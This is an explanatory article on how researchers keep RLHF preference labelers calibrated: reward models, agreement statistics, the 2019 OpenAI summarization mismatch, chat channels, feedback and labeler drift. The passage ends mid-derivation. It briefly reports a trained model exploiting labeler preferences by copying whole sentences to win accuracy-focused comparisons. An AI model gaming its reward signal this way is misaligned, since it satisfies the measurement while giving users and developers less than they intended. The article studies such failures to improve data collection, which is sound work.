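# Continuous Calibration Between Researchers and Preference Labelers During Data Collection

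## What preference labels are and why contact with labelers continues after hiring

Preference labelers are people whom AI developers pay to judge which of two or more outputs from a model is better. Their judgments are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models toward behavior that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers usually test and train labelers before the work begins. Many then go on correcting them for as long as labels come in: researchers answer questions in a chat room, point out judgments they disagree with, rewrite the instructions, and label some of the items again themselves. The aim is calibration, meaning that labelers' judgments come into line with a standard the researchers set. (Statisticians also use the word for forecasts whose stated probabilities match how often things happen. The two senses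 are unrelated.)

Preference labels should reflect developer intent, meaning the kind of output the company would endorse on reflection. But labelers only see a few researchers make choices on particular items, so it is unclear whether they learn that intent or only the taste of whoever corrects them.

### From a comparison to a trained model

In the simplest version of the task, a labeler reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers ask for choices because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The choice is relative, so when both answers are wrong, the label records which is less wrong. Some interfaces also have labelers rate how strong the preference is on a scale of five or eight points, though developers commonly reduce this to a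 winner and a loser before training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The labels train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. The training rests on an assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person picks output A over output B depend only on the gap between their scores:

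$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

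The formula has no term for who made the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual interpretation, in which each output has a hidden utility that a labeler perceives with some random error. Random error mostly averages out over thousands of labels, but a preference that the labelers share and the researchers do not ends up in the score.

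After that the reward model stands in for the labelers. The model under training (the policy) writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward outputs with higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty when the policy strays from the model it started as:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, ρ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text natural and keeps the policy close to the kind of output for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used at most 60,000 labels to train a reward model that then scored two million outputs, so each label could affect many scores.

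### Agreement, and agreement on the right thing

The basic measure of consistency is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people choose the same output. It is hard to read without knowing how often they would agree by luck, which is half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a researcher and a labeler judge the same 100 pairs and choose alike on 74. The researcher picks the left-hand output 50 times, the labeler 60 times. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50 of the pairs, so κ = (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck.

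Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. Two labelers who each flag a random 5% of outputs as violent will agree on about 90% of all outputs by chance alone. Kappa is an imperfect correction, since its value depends on how common each answer is, and the verbal grades people attach to it ("moderate", "substantial") are based on little more than opinion.

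Neither number is enough to establish whether the labels are good. Reliability is the extent to which people agree, and validity is whether they are judging the right thing. Labelers who always picked the longer answer would agree perfectly, but their labels would be useless for most purposes. Agreement between labelers therefore measures only reliability. Researcher–labeler agreement comes closer to measuring validity, but only to the extent that the researcher's choices match what the developer wants.

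Some recent work questions whether labelers have settled preferences for labels to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing only the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for nearly one prompt in five. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their recorded preferences, and the resulting instability carried into the reward models without visibly changing the standard metrics. If labelers' preferences are this unstable, a researcher who explains the right choice is partly creating the preference that the next label records.

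### The mismatch of 2019

The practice of staying in close contact with labelers grew out of a disappointing project at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a language model to continue stories in a happy tone and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers saw four outputs and chose the best. The researchers had no direct contact with most of the labelers. They sent written instructions and about 100 example comparisons to a vendor, Scale AI, which taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. Freelancers then had to pass a test made up of items on which several trusted labelers had agreed. Scale only sometimes checked quality against the researchers' own labels.

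Afterwards two of the authors labeled 100 items that five labelers had already judged. Ziegler and colleagues reported these rates of agreement:

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

(The main text of the same paper gives 38% and 46% as the author–labeler rates, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat them. The detailed table in the appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labelers.)

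Taking chance agreement as 25%, the kappa between authors and labelers is about 0.25 for the continuations and 0.17 for the summaries. Between two authors it is nearly 0.5, which is still not high. The task was hard even for the authors who designed it, partly because the four outputs often came from the same model and were similar, and partly because a summary can be accurate but badly written, or well written but inaccurate, and there was no set rule for weighing one fault against another.

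Which pairs agree more often is more informative here than how often they agree. If labelers were just noisier versions of the authors, an author and a labeler should agree more often than two labelers do, because only one of the pair is noisy. The happy continuations fit that pattern, but on the summaries labelers agreed with each other more than with the authors, as we would expect if they shared a standard of their own. The sample was small and the gap barely exceeds the stated margins, so on its own this result is only weak evidence.

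Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers took this preference as a warning. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labelers also preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the human summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute the model's copying to the instructions, which told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 from one and 29 from the other were free of unsupported statements. This does not explain why labelers ranked copied text above what people had written. The researchers suggest that checking for copying is quick, so labelers who mainly did that could work fast. They conclude that the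 labelers' idea of quality differed from the one the researchers hoped to teach the model.

They also explain why they failed to catch it. Labels arrived while the model was training, so by the time Scale spotted a weak worker, some of that worker's labels had already gone into the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had ended. A test built from items on which trusted labelers agree won't catch any habit those labelers share.

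In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues instead collected labels in large batches, with time to inspect each one, and kept what they call "a hands-on relationship with labelers". They reported that researchers and labelers agreed on 77% of the two-way choices in one subset of the data, though chance alone would give 50% agreement.

### Why training labelers once is not enough

Better initial instruction would have fixed part of this problem, but the outputs, the researchers' standard and the labelers keep changing after that instruction ends.

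Training on each round of labels is meant to change the model's outputs, and a reward model is less reliable when it scores text unlike the text it learned from. Developers therefore want fresh comparisons of outputs from the current family of models, as Lambert stresses. This means labelers keep seeing kinds of output that their own training did not cover. Copying is one example. The starting model did it some of the time, so instructions that didn't address it looked adequate. The omission began to matter only once training had led the model to copy as a rule.

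The researchers' own idea of quality also changes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine programmers who graded a model's outputs with the help of a software tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they could tell what their criteria were. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Several wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. The paper calls this criteria drift. Longer sessions probably would not end it, according to the paper, because the criteria were adapting to whatever the model produced. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) likewise found flaws in their scoring rubrics by applying them to real writing samples.

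The same thing happened at OpenAI, which adds to the thin evidence from a short study of nine people. Ouyang and colleagues write that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as they came to understand what they wanted to measure. They dropped a question about whether an output was potentially harmful, because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. They also told labelers to put helpfulness first while producing training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a labeler who kept following the first rule would have made mistakes in those evaluations.

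An expert's judgment varies even when the criteria are fixed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability coefficient was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12), so despite its title, the study mainly shows inconsistency within individuals rather than a clear shift across the group. Rating research ideas also differs from comparing chatbot answers. Still, a researcher who labels an item today might label it differently next month.

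The evidence that labelers' own criteria change is weaker. Stiennon and colleagues use "labeler drift" to mean a gradual shift in the criteria labelers apply as new people join and existing labelers gain practice. Psychologists had already found the same problem in trained observers of behavior. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue, growing familiarity with the task and the influence of items seen earlier as possible causes, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a labeler's state during a session could distort labels systematically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and prescribes calibration tasks and periodic audits. Yet when Stiennon and colleagues looked for drift in their own project, they found that labelers' preferences stayed roughly constant. Ziegler and colleagues did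 see drift in an early version of their task, in which labelers scored outputs from 1 to 10 and adjusted their scores as the model's outputs changed. Choosing between outputs is probably less prone to this drift than scoring them one at a time.

### How the four practices connect

Researchers on later OpenAI projects kept in contact with labelers in much the same ways. Stiennon and colleagues ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes talked with labelers by video. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes using the messaging service Slack for instructions, feedback and discussion. The researchers also gave about 5% of tasks to ten labelers each so that they could compare the labelers' choices. Buyers who work through vendors now plan for calibration too. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, data arrives weekly for about six weeks, and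 the first weeks are mostly used for further calibration.

The four practices are a channel for questions, feedback on disagreements, revision of the guidelines, and re-checks in which researchers label items themselves. Each informs the next. For example, a labeler asks in the channel whether a summary copied from the post's first three sentences counts as good, and a researcher says no. Not everyone reads the channel, so the researcher looks through the shared items for labelers who still choose copied summaries and explains the preferred choice to them. When the same explanation keeps coming up, the instructions are at fault, and the researcher adds a rule about copying. Labels made before the new rule may mean something different from those made after it.

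The researchers then label a fresh sample and compare their choices with the labelers'. Where the two still differ, the researchers either send the items back as feedback or find that the new rule was badly written and reopen the discussion in the channel. This process would probably have exposed the copying in 2019, because the researchers on that project knew they did not want it. But it treats a researcher's choice as the right answer at every step, so it cannot reveal a preference that the researchers brought with them.

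## Shared channels where labelers ask and researchers answer

Written instructions cannot settle every comparison, so labelers need somewhere to ask questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who painted *The Starry Night* and when. One output correctly answers that Vincent van Gogh painted it, probably in June 1889, and suggests checking the date. The other says without hedging that he painted it in 1888, which is a year too early, but it is better to read because it adds a lively paragraph about the picture.

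In their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues handled this sort of trade-off by telling labelers to prefer the more truthful output unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Art history is not high-stakes, but the rule doesn't specify whether being off by one year is a slight error, or whether a lively paragraph makes an answer much more helpful. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that labelers ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant, but two careful people could easily answer that differently.

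### From one question to an unwritten rule

A labeler posts a pair of answers in the channel. An hour later a researcher replies that the hedged answer is better, and thirty other labelers read the reply.

The researcher's reply settles one pair, but the labelers who read it have to infer how it applies to the next. It is consistent with several rules, such as that any factual error loses or that hedging is good in itself. Two days later, one of the thirty labelers compares a direct, correct answer with an equally correct one that has three caveats, remembers that "we prefer hedging", and picks the one with caveats. The labeler is now applying a rule that nobody wrote down and that the researcher would reject.

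Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT. Given a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model generated an answer that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such answers arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned to favor hedging. They did not test this explanation, and the guidance came from written instructions rather than a chat reply, but a one-line reply in a channel is even easier to apply too broadly.

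A better reply includes the reason and the case where the answer would change: "The hedged one, because the other date is wrong. If both dates were right, I'd take the confident one." This takes one more sentence, but it keeps labelers from concluding that researchers prefer hedging in general.

The reply also depends on which researcher writes it. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. Labelers presumably ask mostly about hard ones, so a different researcher would often have given the opposite answer. Researchers can keep their replies consistent by settling contested cases among themselves before anyone answers, though this does not guarantee that the replies match developer intent. Ouyang and colleagues cite their chat-room answers about edge cases as one reason their models are aligned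 to the researchers' own preferences.

### Channels in small teams

Labelers on the summarization project particularly needed a channel for questions because the instructions deliberately left them to decide how to weigh the qualities of a summary. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They told labelers that there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another, and that labelers would learn this through practice and feedback.

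The researchers' chat room, office hours and video calls did somewhat different jobs. In the chat room labelers asked for clarification and also discussed difficult comparisons among themselves. The researchers used one-on-one calls to talk through points of disagreement. A call gives a researcher time to find out why a labeler chose as they did, which a short written reply rarely does, but no other labeler hears it. For a separate task, in which labelers scored summaries on several qualities, the researchers put common questions from the first few labelers into an FAQ. (Turning replies into written rules brings problems of its own, because labels are still coming in while the rules change.)

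Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 full-time contractors because a small team made close communication easier. They acknowledge that such a small team does not represent the people who use the models. Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey and said they appreciated the researchers' helpfulness and level of communication. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. However, about half the team did not reply, and a labeler can feel well informed while misunderstanding what the researchers want.

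The labelers for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* kept in touch with the researchers over Slack and earned an hourly wage. (Anthropic has used a Slack channel with labelers too.) Stiennon and colleagues also paid by the hour, however many comparisons a labeler completed. The pay scheme matters because hourly labelers don't lose pay when they stop to read the channel.

By early 2023, OpenAI staff were meeting with labelers every week to answer their questions and clarify the guidance, according to *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a post OpenAI wrote after users complained of political bias in ChatGPT. Some of the guidance was specific, such as a ban on completing requests for illegal content. Some was broad, such as avoiding taking a position on controversial topics, which requires each labeler to decide what counts as controversial. Meetings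 are probably most useful for broad rules. The post is OpenAI's account of its own practice, and it gives no evidence that the meetings made labels more consistent.

OpenAI also writes that it learned a lot from the reviewers' expertise. Learning from labelers is an underrated use of a shared channel. Data workers are well placed to notice trends in a dataset, such as the poor representation of some groups, but according to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) they have historically not been asked for their perspectives. When ten labelers ask about hedged answers in one week, researchers learn that the instructions have a gap before it shows up in the labels.

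### Channels with thousands of labelers

Recent projects are far larger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. The project has instruction guides and Slack channels, as the small teams did. One guide prescribes a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", while other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Labelers could use a channel to ask where warmth becomes flattery.

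A week later, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that some OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. At that size, researchers cannot answer everyone. If each labeler asks one question a week and each reply takes five minutes, a team of 40 needs a little over three hours of a researcher's time each week. A team of 10,000 needs more than 800 hours, the full-time work of about 21 people.

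Other people therefore stand between the researchers and the labelers. Contractors review other contractors' work, and workers ask each other for advice in the Slack channels. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires people for AI training, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that another firm, Crossing Hurdles, recruited for Project Lily. A channel also doesn't help with labelers who have stopped trying. One contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they chose outputs at random or picked the worst one on purpose.

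Workers' accounts suggest that guidance often fails to get through such chains. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and TechEquity (an advocacy group), draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work.

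That differs sharply from the contentment of the 19 labelers on the InstructGPT project, though the comparison is loose. The union's respondents worked for many employers, and some did other kinds of data work, such as rating search results. A union and an advocacy group had reason to look for grievances, just as OpenAI's researchers had reason to hope for praise. Still, these factors can't fully explain a figure as high as 87%, and the difference is in the direction we would expect if close contact becomes harder as projects grow.

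### Answers that reach only some labelers

A reply in a channel helps only the people who read it. Imagine that labelers who have seen the reply about van Gogh choose the hedged answer in 90% of similar pairs, while everyone else splits evenly. Two labelers who have both read it agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Any other pair of labelers agrees 50% of the time. If half the team has read the reply, only a quarter of the possible pairs are pairs of readers, and overall agreement is

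$$0.25 \times 0.82 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.58$$

Reaching half the team thus raises agreement from 50% to 58%, a quarter of the gain from reaching everyone.

The reward model also learns a weaker version of the rule. When only half the team has read the reply, labelers choose the hedged answer 70% of the time overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the hedged answer then scores about 0.85 points higher than the alternative, compared with 2.2 points if everyone had read the reply. The researchers believe they have settled the matter, but the score mixes the choices of labelers who follow their answer with those of labelers who have no preference.

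Some labelers miss replies because they join late, and others because they would lose pay by taking the time to read them. A worker in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* joined the Slack channel of a project on which hundreds of people were already working. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on researchers' interviews with more than 50 contractors for the training platform Outlier and its competitors, and reports that Outlier mostly doesn't pay for time in training and meetings. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a leading lab's project describes her onboarding as isolating and short of human guidance. Soon afterwards, the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the workforce. Under those terms, labelers who read a long thread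 before labeling earn less for their time.

Researchers can show the reply in the labeling tool, with its date and the reason for it, beside the next item of the same kind, so that labelers don't have to look for it. They can also pay labelers for the minute it takes to read. A short test item on the same point can then show who has understood it. This is easiest for developers who control their own interface, as Stiennon and colleagues did by building a website for their labelers.

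### Answers from people who do not know the intent

A reviewer who gets the van Gogh question may never have spoken to a researcher. If the instructions don't cover the case, the reviewer can admit that or guess, and labelers reading the channel can't tell a confident guess from an answer from the developer. They have good reason to follow the guess, since the reviewer may also check their work. Labelers and reviewers then agree with each other more often without agreeing more with the researchers. The 2019 project at OpenAI ran a similar risk when a vendor's trusted labelers taught the task to everyone else.

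Mint's *An AI job boom?* reports on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, who often had no way of knowing which company they were labeling for, or whether a human or an AI agent assessed their work. Most of the ten did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images. The developer's identity hardly matters for those tasks, but it matters much more when labelers have to judge how warm a chatbot should be.

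The reviewers' other duties may also discourage questions. On the projects Cox investigated, reviewers look for labelers who use AI to do their work, and an internal document forbids reviewers to explain why they suspect someone, because an explanation would help cheaters avoid detection. Labelers who know that the person answering their questions may also be investigating them could hesitate to admit confusion.

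Reviewers should answer a question only when they can point to a written instruction or an earlier reply from a researcher. They should send anything else to the researchers and note in the channel that the question is still open. A Project Lily instruction guide has a similar rule for another purpose, requiring contractors to escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information. Researchers should also answer a sample of the questions reviewers have already answered, without seeing the reviewers' replies. Frequent mismatches would mean that the reviewers are applying their own standard. All of this takes work, but apart from this sample, researchers need to answer only new questions.

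### Labelers who discuss an item before judging it

Discussion increases agreement: researchers on the summarization project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over, compared with 80% on the easiest comparisons. Part of that gain may be real, because one person points out an error the others missed. But part may be deference to whoever spoke first or sounded most certain, and you can't tell which from the final labels.

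Deference is costly because separate opinions are worth more than repeated ones. Suppose each of three labelers matches the researchers' choice 72% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of the three then matches it about 81% of the time:

$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

If the second and third labelers copy the first, all three always agree, but the majority is right only 72% of the time, the same as one labeler alone. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. It would have reached 81% if labelers had made mistakes independently. Shared mistakes could explain the gap, whether labelers made them because they had talked or because some pairs are hard for everyone.

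The fix is to record each labeler's own choice before opening the discussion. The labeling tool locks the first choice, the labeler posts the question, and the tool records any change of mind as a second label alongside the first. A labeler who is stuck can still answer, since a confidence scale like the nine-point one on the summarization project lets them record a very slight preference. For items in the shared pool, the thread should stay closed until everyone assigned to the item has judged it. Otherwise the labels that researchers use to measure agreement won't be independent.

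Two existing practices are partial precedents. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what a summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, and found that this revealed ambiguities the labelers might otherwise have missed. Project Lily's contractors summarize what the user wants before rating any responses. Both steps have people commit to a reading before later information can influence it, although neither was meant to protect labels from group discussion.

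Keeping both labels also helps researchers decide which one to train on. If the thread revealed a fact, such as the wrong date in the van Gogh answer, the second label is better. If it contained only someone's opinion, the first is a more accurate record of what that labeler prefers. Researchers should also choose an output before they read the thread, because a labeler who writes "B has the date wrong, but surely B?" is already arguing for an answer.

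## Researcher feedback on individual disagreements

A shared channel helps only with items that labelers are unsure about. A labeler who has misunderstood a rule but feels sure of it has no reason to ask, so researchers have to find the disagreement themselves and show the labeler what they would have chosen.

### Feedback steps on the summarization project

Stiennon and colleagues began by doing many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the cases where choices differed. They wrote instructions for a larger group only after these discussions.

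New labelers went through paid training on a common set of summaries. For some pairs, as soon as they had chosen a summary, they learned which one the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Because the researchers also selected for agreement, high agreement among the labelers who stayed doesn't measure how much they learned from the feedback.

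Once ordinary work began, most comparisons went to a single labeler, so there was no other choice to compare theirs with. The researchers therefore drew 10–20% of each labeler's items from a shared pool. They used agreement on these items as a crude measure of quality, and could show labelers the cases on which they had disagreed. A labeler who does 400 comparisons a month would see 40 to 80 shared items. Since labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, they would differ from any one colleague on roughly 11 to 22 of these. This feedback is weaker than the feedback in training, because the colleague may be the one who is wrong.

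Stiennon and colleagues also did the labelers' task themselves from time to time, to learn how much to rely on each labeler's stated confidence. Because people use confidence ratings very differently, they set a separate threshold for each labeler, above which they could expect labels to match their own choices 80% of the time on average. Suppose two labelers each use four confidence levels equally often. The first matches the researchers' choices 62% of the time at the lowest level, then 70%, 82% and 90%, so the top three levels together match about 81% of the time. The second is more self-assured, with rates of 60%, 66%, 74% and 86%, and reaches 80% only on the top two levels.

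The researchers applied the thresholds only to the validation set, the held-back labels they used to choose between reward models. This gave their own preferences a second influence on the result, because they chose the reward model that best predicted labels likely to match theirs. Applying the same filter to the training data made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labelers with poor agreement did not help either. A noisy label is probably better than none, but these findings are also a reason not to assume that a labeler who often disagrees has nothing to contribute.

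### Four reasons for the same choice

In the earlier example of two answers about *The Starry Night*, four labelers might choose the lively answer with the wrong date, while a researcher would choose the hedged one. The first labeler misread 1888 as 1889. The second believes, contrary to the instructions, that truthfulness doesn't matter on low-stakes subjects. The third understands the instructions but considers an error of one year slight, which the instructions leave open. The fourth agrees with the researcher about the facts and the rule, but finds a lively paragraph far more helpful than the researcher does.

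Although the four labels are identical, only two are clearly mistakes. The labeler who slipped only needs to see the item again. Feedback is most useful for the labeler who misread a rule, because the researcher can point to a written sentence and the labeler can check it. The third labeler did nothing wrong. If the researcher tells only this person that a wrong year is a serious error, the other labelers will still be guessing, so the researcher should answer the question in the guidelines instead. Correcting the fourth labeler replaces one person's taste with another's, which is appropriate only if the developer has decided what it wants.

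*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. The two can be hard to separate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that sources of disagreement interact, for example when people from different backgrounds read the same ambiguous text differently. A researcher cannot distinguish these cases from the label alone. The labeling website for the summarization project let labelers explain a decision, and researchers should read that explanation before they correct anyone.

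It would help to know how common each kind of disagreement is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. People disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them feeling strongly, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then classified samples of these disagreements by cause:

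| What the disagreement turned on | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| An error in an output | 14% | 24% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One style of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

(One disagreement can have several causes. Two rarer ones, at 4–5%, are not in the table.)

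Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' mistakes. Even their category for errors covers errors in the outputs, which some labelers missed and others noticed but minded less. However, their method probably undercounts labelers' mistakes. They inferred causes from the outputs after the fact, and their scheme has no category for inattention, so a wrong click on a pair of unequal length would look like a disagreement about length. When three of them independently classified the same disagreements, their kappa was just under 0.6.

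In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and write a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, the same people saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and marked which made sense. They stood by 89% of their own reasons. After the researchers removed the labels people no longer stood by, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is full agreement. Some people may have rejected their own label because a colleague's reason persuaded them, not because they noticed a slip. Still, the results suggest that slips are a real but minor part of disagreement, at least on ambiguous items like these, on which earlier labelers had also disagreed.

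Showing the labeler a second, similar pair can help the researcher tell a slip from a preference, but not when the labeler has no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the typical annotator in two widely used datasets treats similar prompts inconsistently.

When labelers disagree about length or format, the developer's goals determine whether the rules have a gap or the labelers have legitimately different preferences. A developer that wants short answers can add that to the rules, and later disagreements are then mistakes. But if it wants to serve people who like either short or long answers, the disagreement is information about those preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, and that a model trained to predict a distribution of scores was better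 at distinguishing the two cases. Feedback that persuades every labeler to agree with the researcher removes the disagreement before any model can learn from it.

### Measured effects of feedback

Few direct before-and-after measurements exist, and the closest ones come from related tasks. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology rate chatbot replies to people seeking mental-health support. Each trainee made about 400 judgments, attended a workshop on the disagreements, then made about 400 more. Average agreement with the consensus of three experts rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. Six trainees gained between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points, and one lost 0.9.

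The researchers left the trainee who got worse out of the average and report a gain of 4.6 points for the other six. The average gain for all seven is 3.8 points. The two rounds used different items, so the second set may have been easier.

A gain in raw agreement can also disappear after correction for chance. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two annotators judge whether AI agents had followed company policy in 120 customer-service conversations. They agreed on 65.0%. After one meeting they amended the guideline to count an agent who fixed its own mistake as compliant, and judged the same conversations again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa, which corrects for chance, fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators now answered "compliant" most of the time, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, a correction less sensitive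 to lopsided answers, rose from 0.315 to 0.595, so whether the meeting appears to have helped depends on the correction used.

Repeated meetings may improve agreement more. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators classified psychological defenses in conversations over four practice rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Kappa fell to 0.426 in the second round, after the procedure changed, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. The improvement lasted into the formal annotation, where kappa was 0.639, although by then software was suggesting labels to both annotators. Because the two had met repeatedly, they may have learned each other's habits as well as the task.

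None of these three studies had a comparison group that did the later rounds without feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared the same people with and without it. In the study, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that can be a sign of leukemia. Each person judged 360 images while being told immediately after each one whether they were right, and 360 without being told. In each block of 360, half the cells were blasts at first, then 20%.

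Accuracy was only slightly higher with feedback than without, at 68.6% versus 66.8% for novices (p = 0.086) and 80.1% versus 79.3% for professionals. Feedback had no reliable effect on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart regardless of which answer they favor. But feedback did make people more reluctant to report a blast as blasts became rare. Novices stayed reluctant in the next block, where half the cells were blasts again and they received no feedback. Their decision threshold in that block averaged 0.89, compared with 0.04 for novices who had not yet had feedback (zero means favoring neither answer).

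Labelers could become biased in the same way. If researchers mostly send back items where a labeler missed a factual error, labelers may start to report errors more readily without getting any better at spotting them. The mix of items in feedback should therefore resemble ordinary work and include choices the labeler got right. However, Lyu and colleagues told people only whether they were correct, and a researcher who gives reasons might teach more.

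*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) has the most carefully designed feedback in this group, but it also raises a doubt about the reference labels. Its benchmark contains 1,000 pairs of Chinese policy directives, and experts judge whether the later directive continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one, or concerns something else. To make coders' judgments more consistent, the researchers made an "adjudication packet" with a guide to the rules and 90 worked pairs, each showing two coders' labels, the reference label and a written reason. The packet also includes a blind test of 30 pairs to take before and after training. The paper reports only the scores from after training, so the gain is unknown.

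Two newly trained coders agreed with each other on 67% of the test pairs (κ = 0.519), but matched the reference answers on only 17% and 13%. Chang and colleagues had filled the test with contested pairs, and the reference labels followed an older, looser instruction about when two directives are related. A later audit changed 60 of the benchmark's reference labels, including three in the test, and both coders had given the corrected answer for all three. Researchers giving feedback based on the original labels would have told the coders that those three answers were wrong.

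### Who is wrong when a labeler and a researcher disagree

On the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, on the subset of comparisons that researchers had labeled most. These two figures allow a rough estimate of who was wrong when they differed. Assume that every pair has one correct answer and that people make mistakes independently. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability q,

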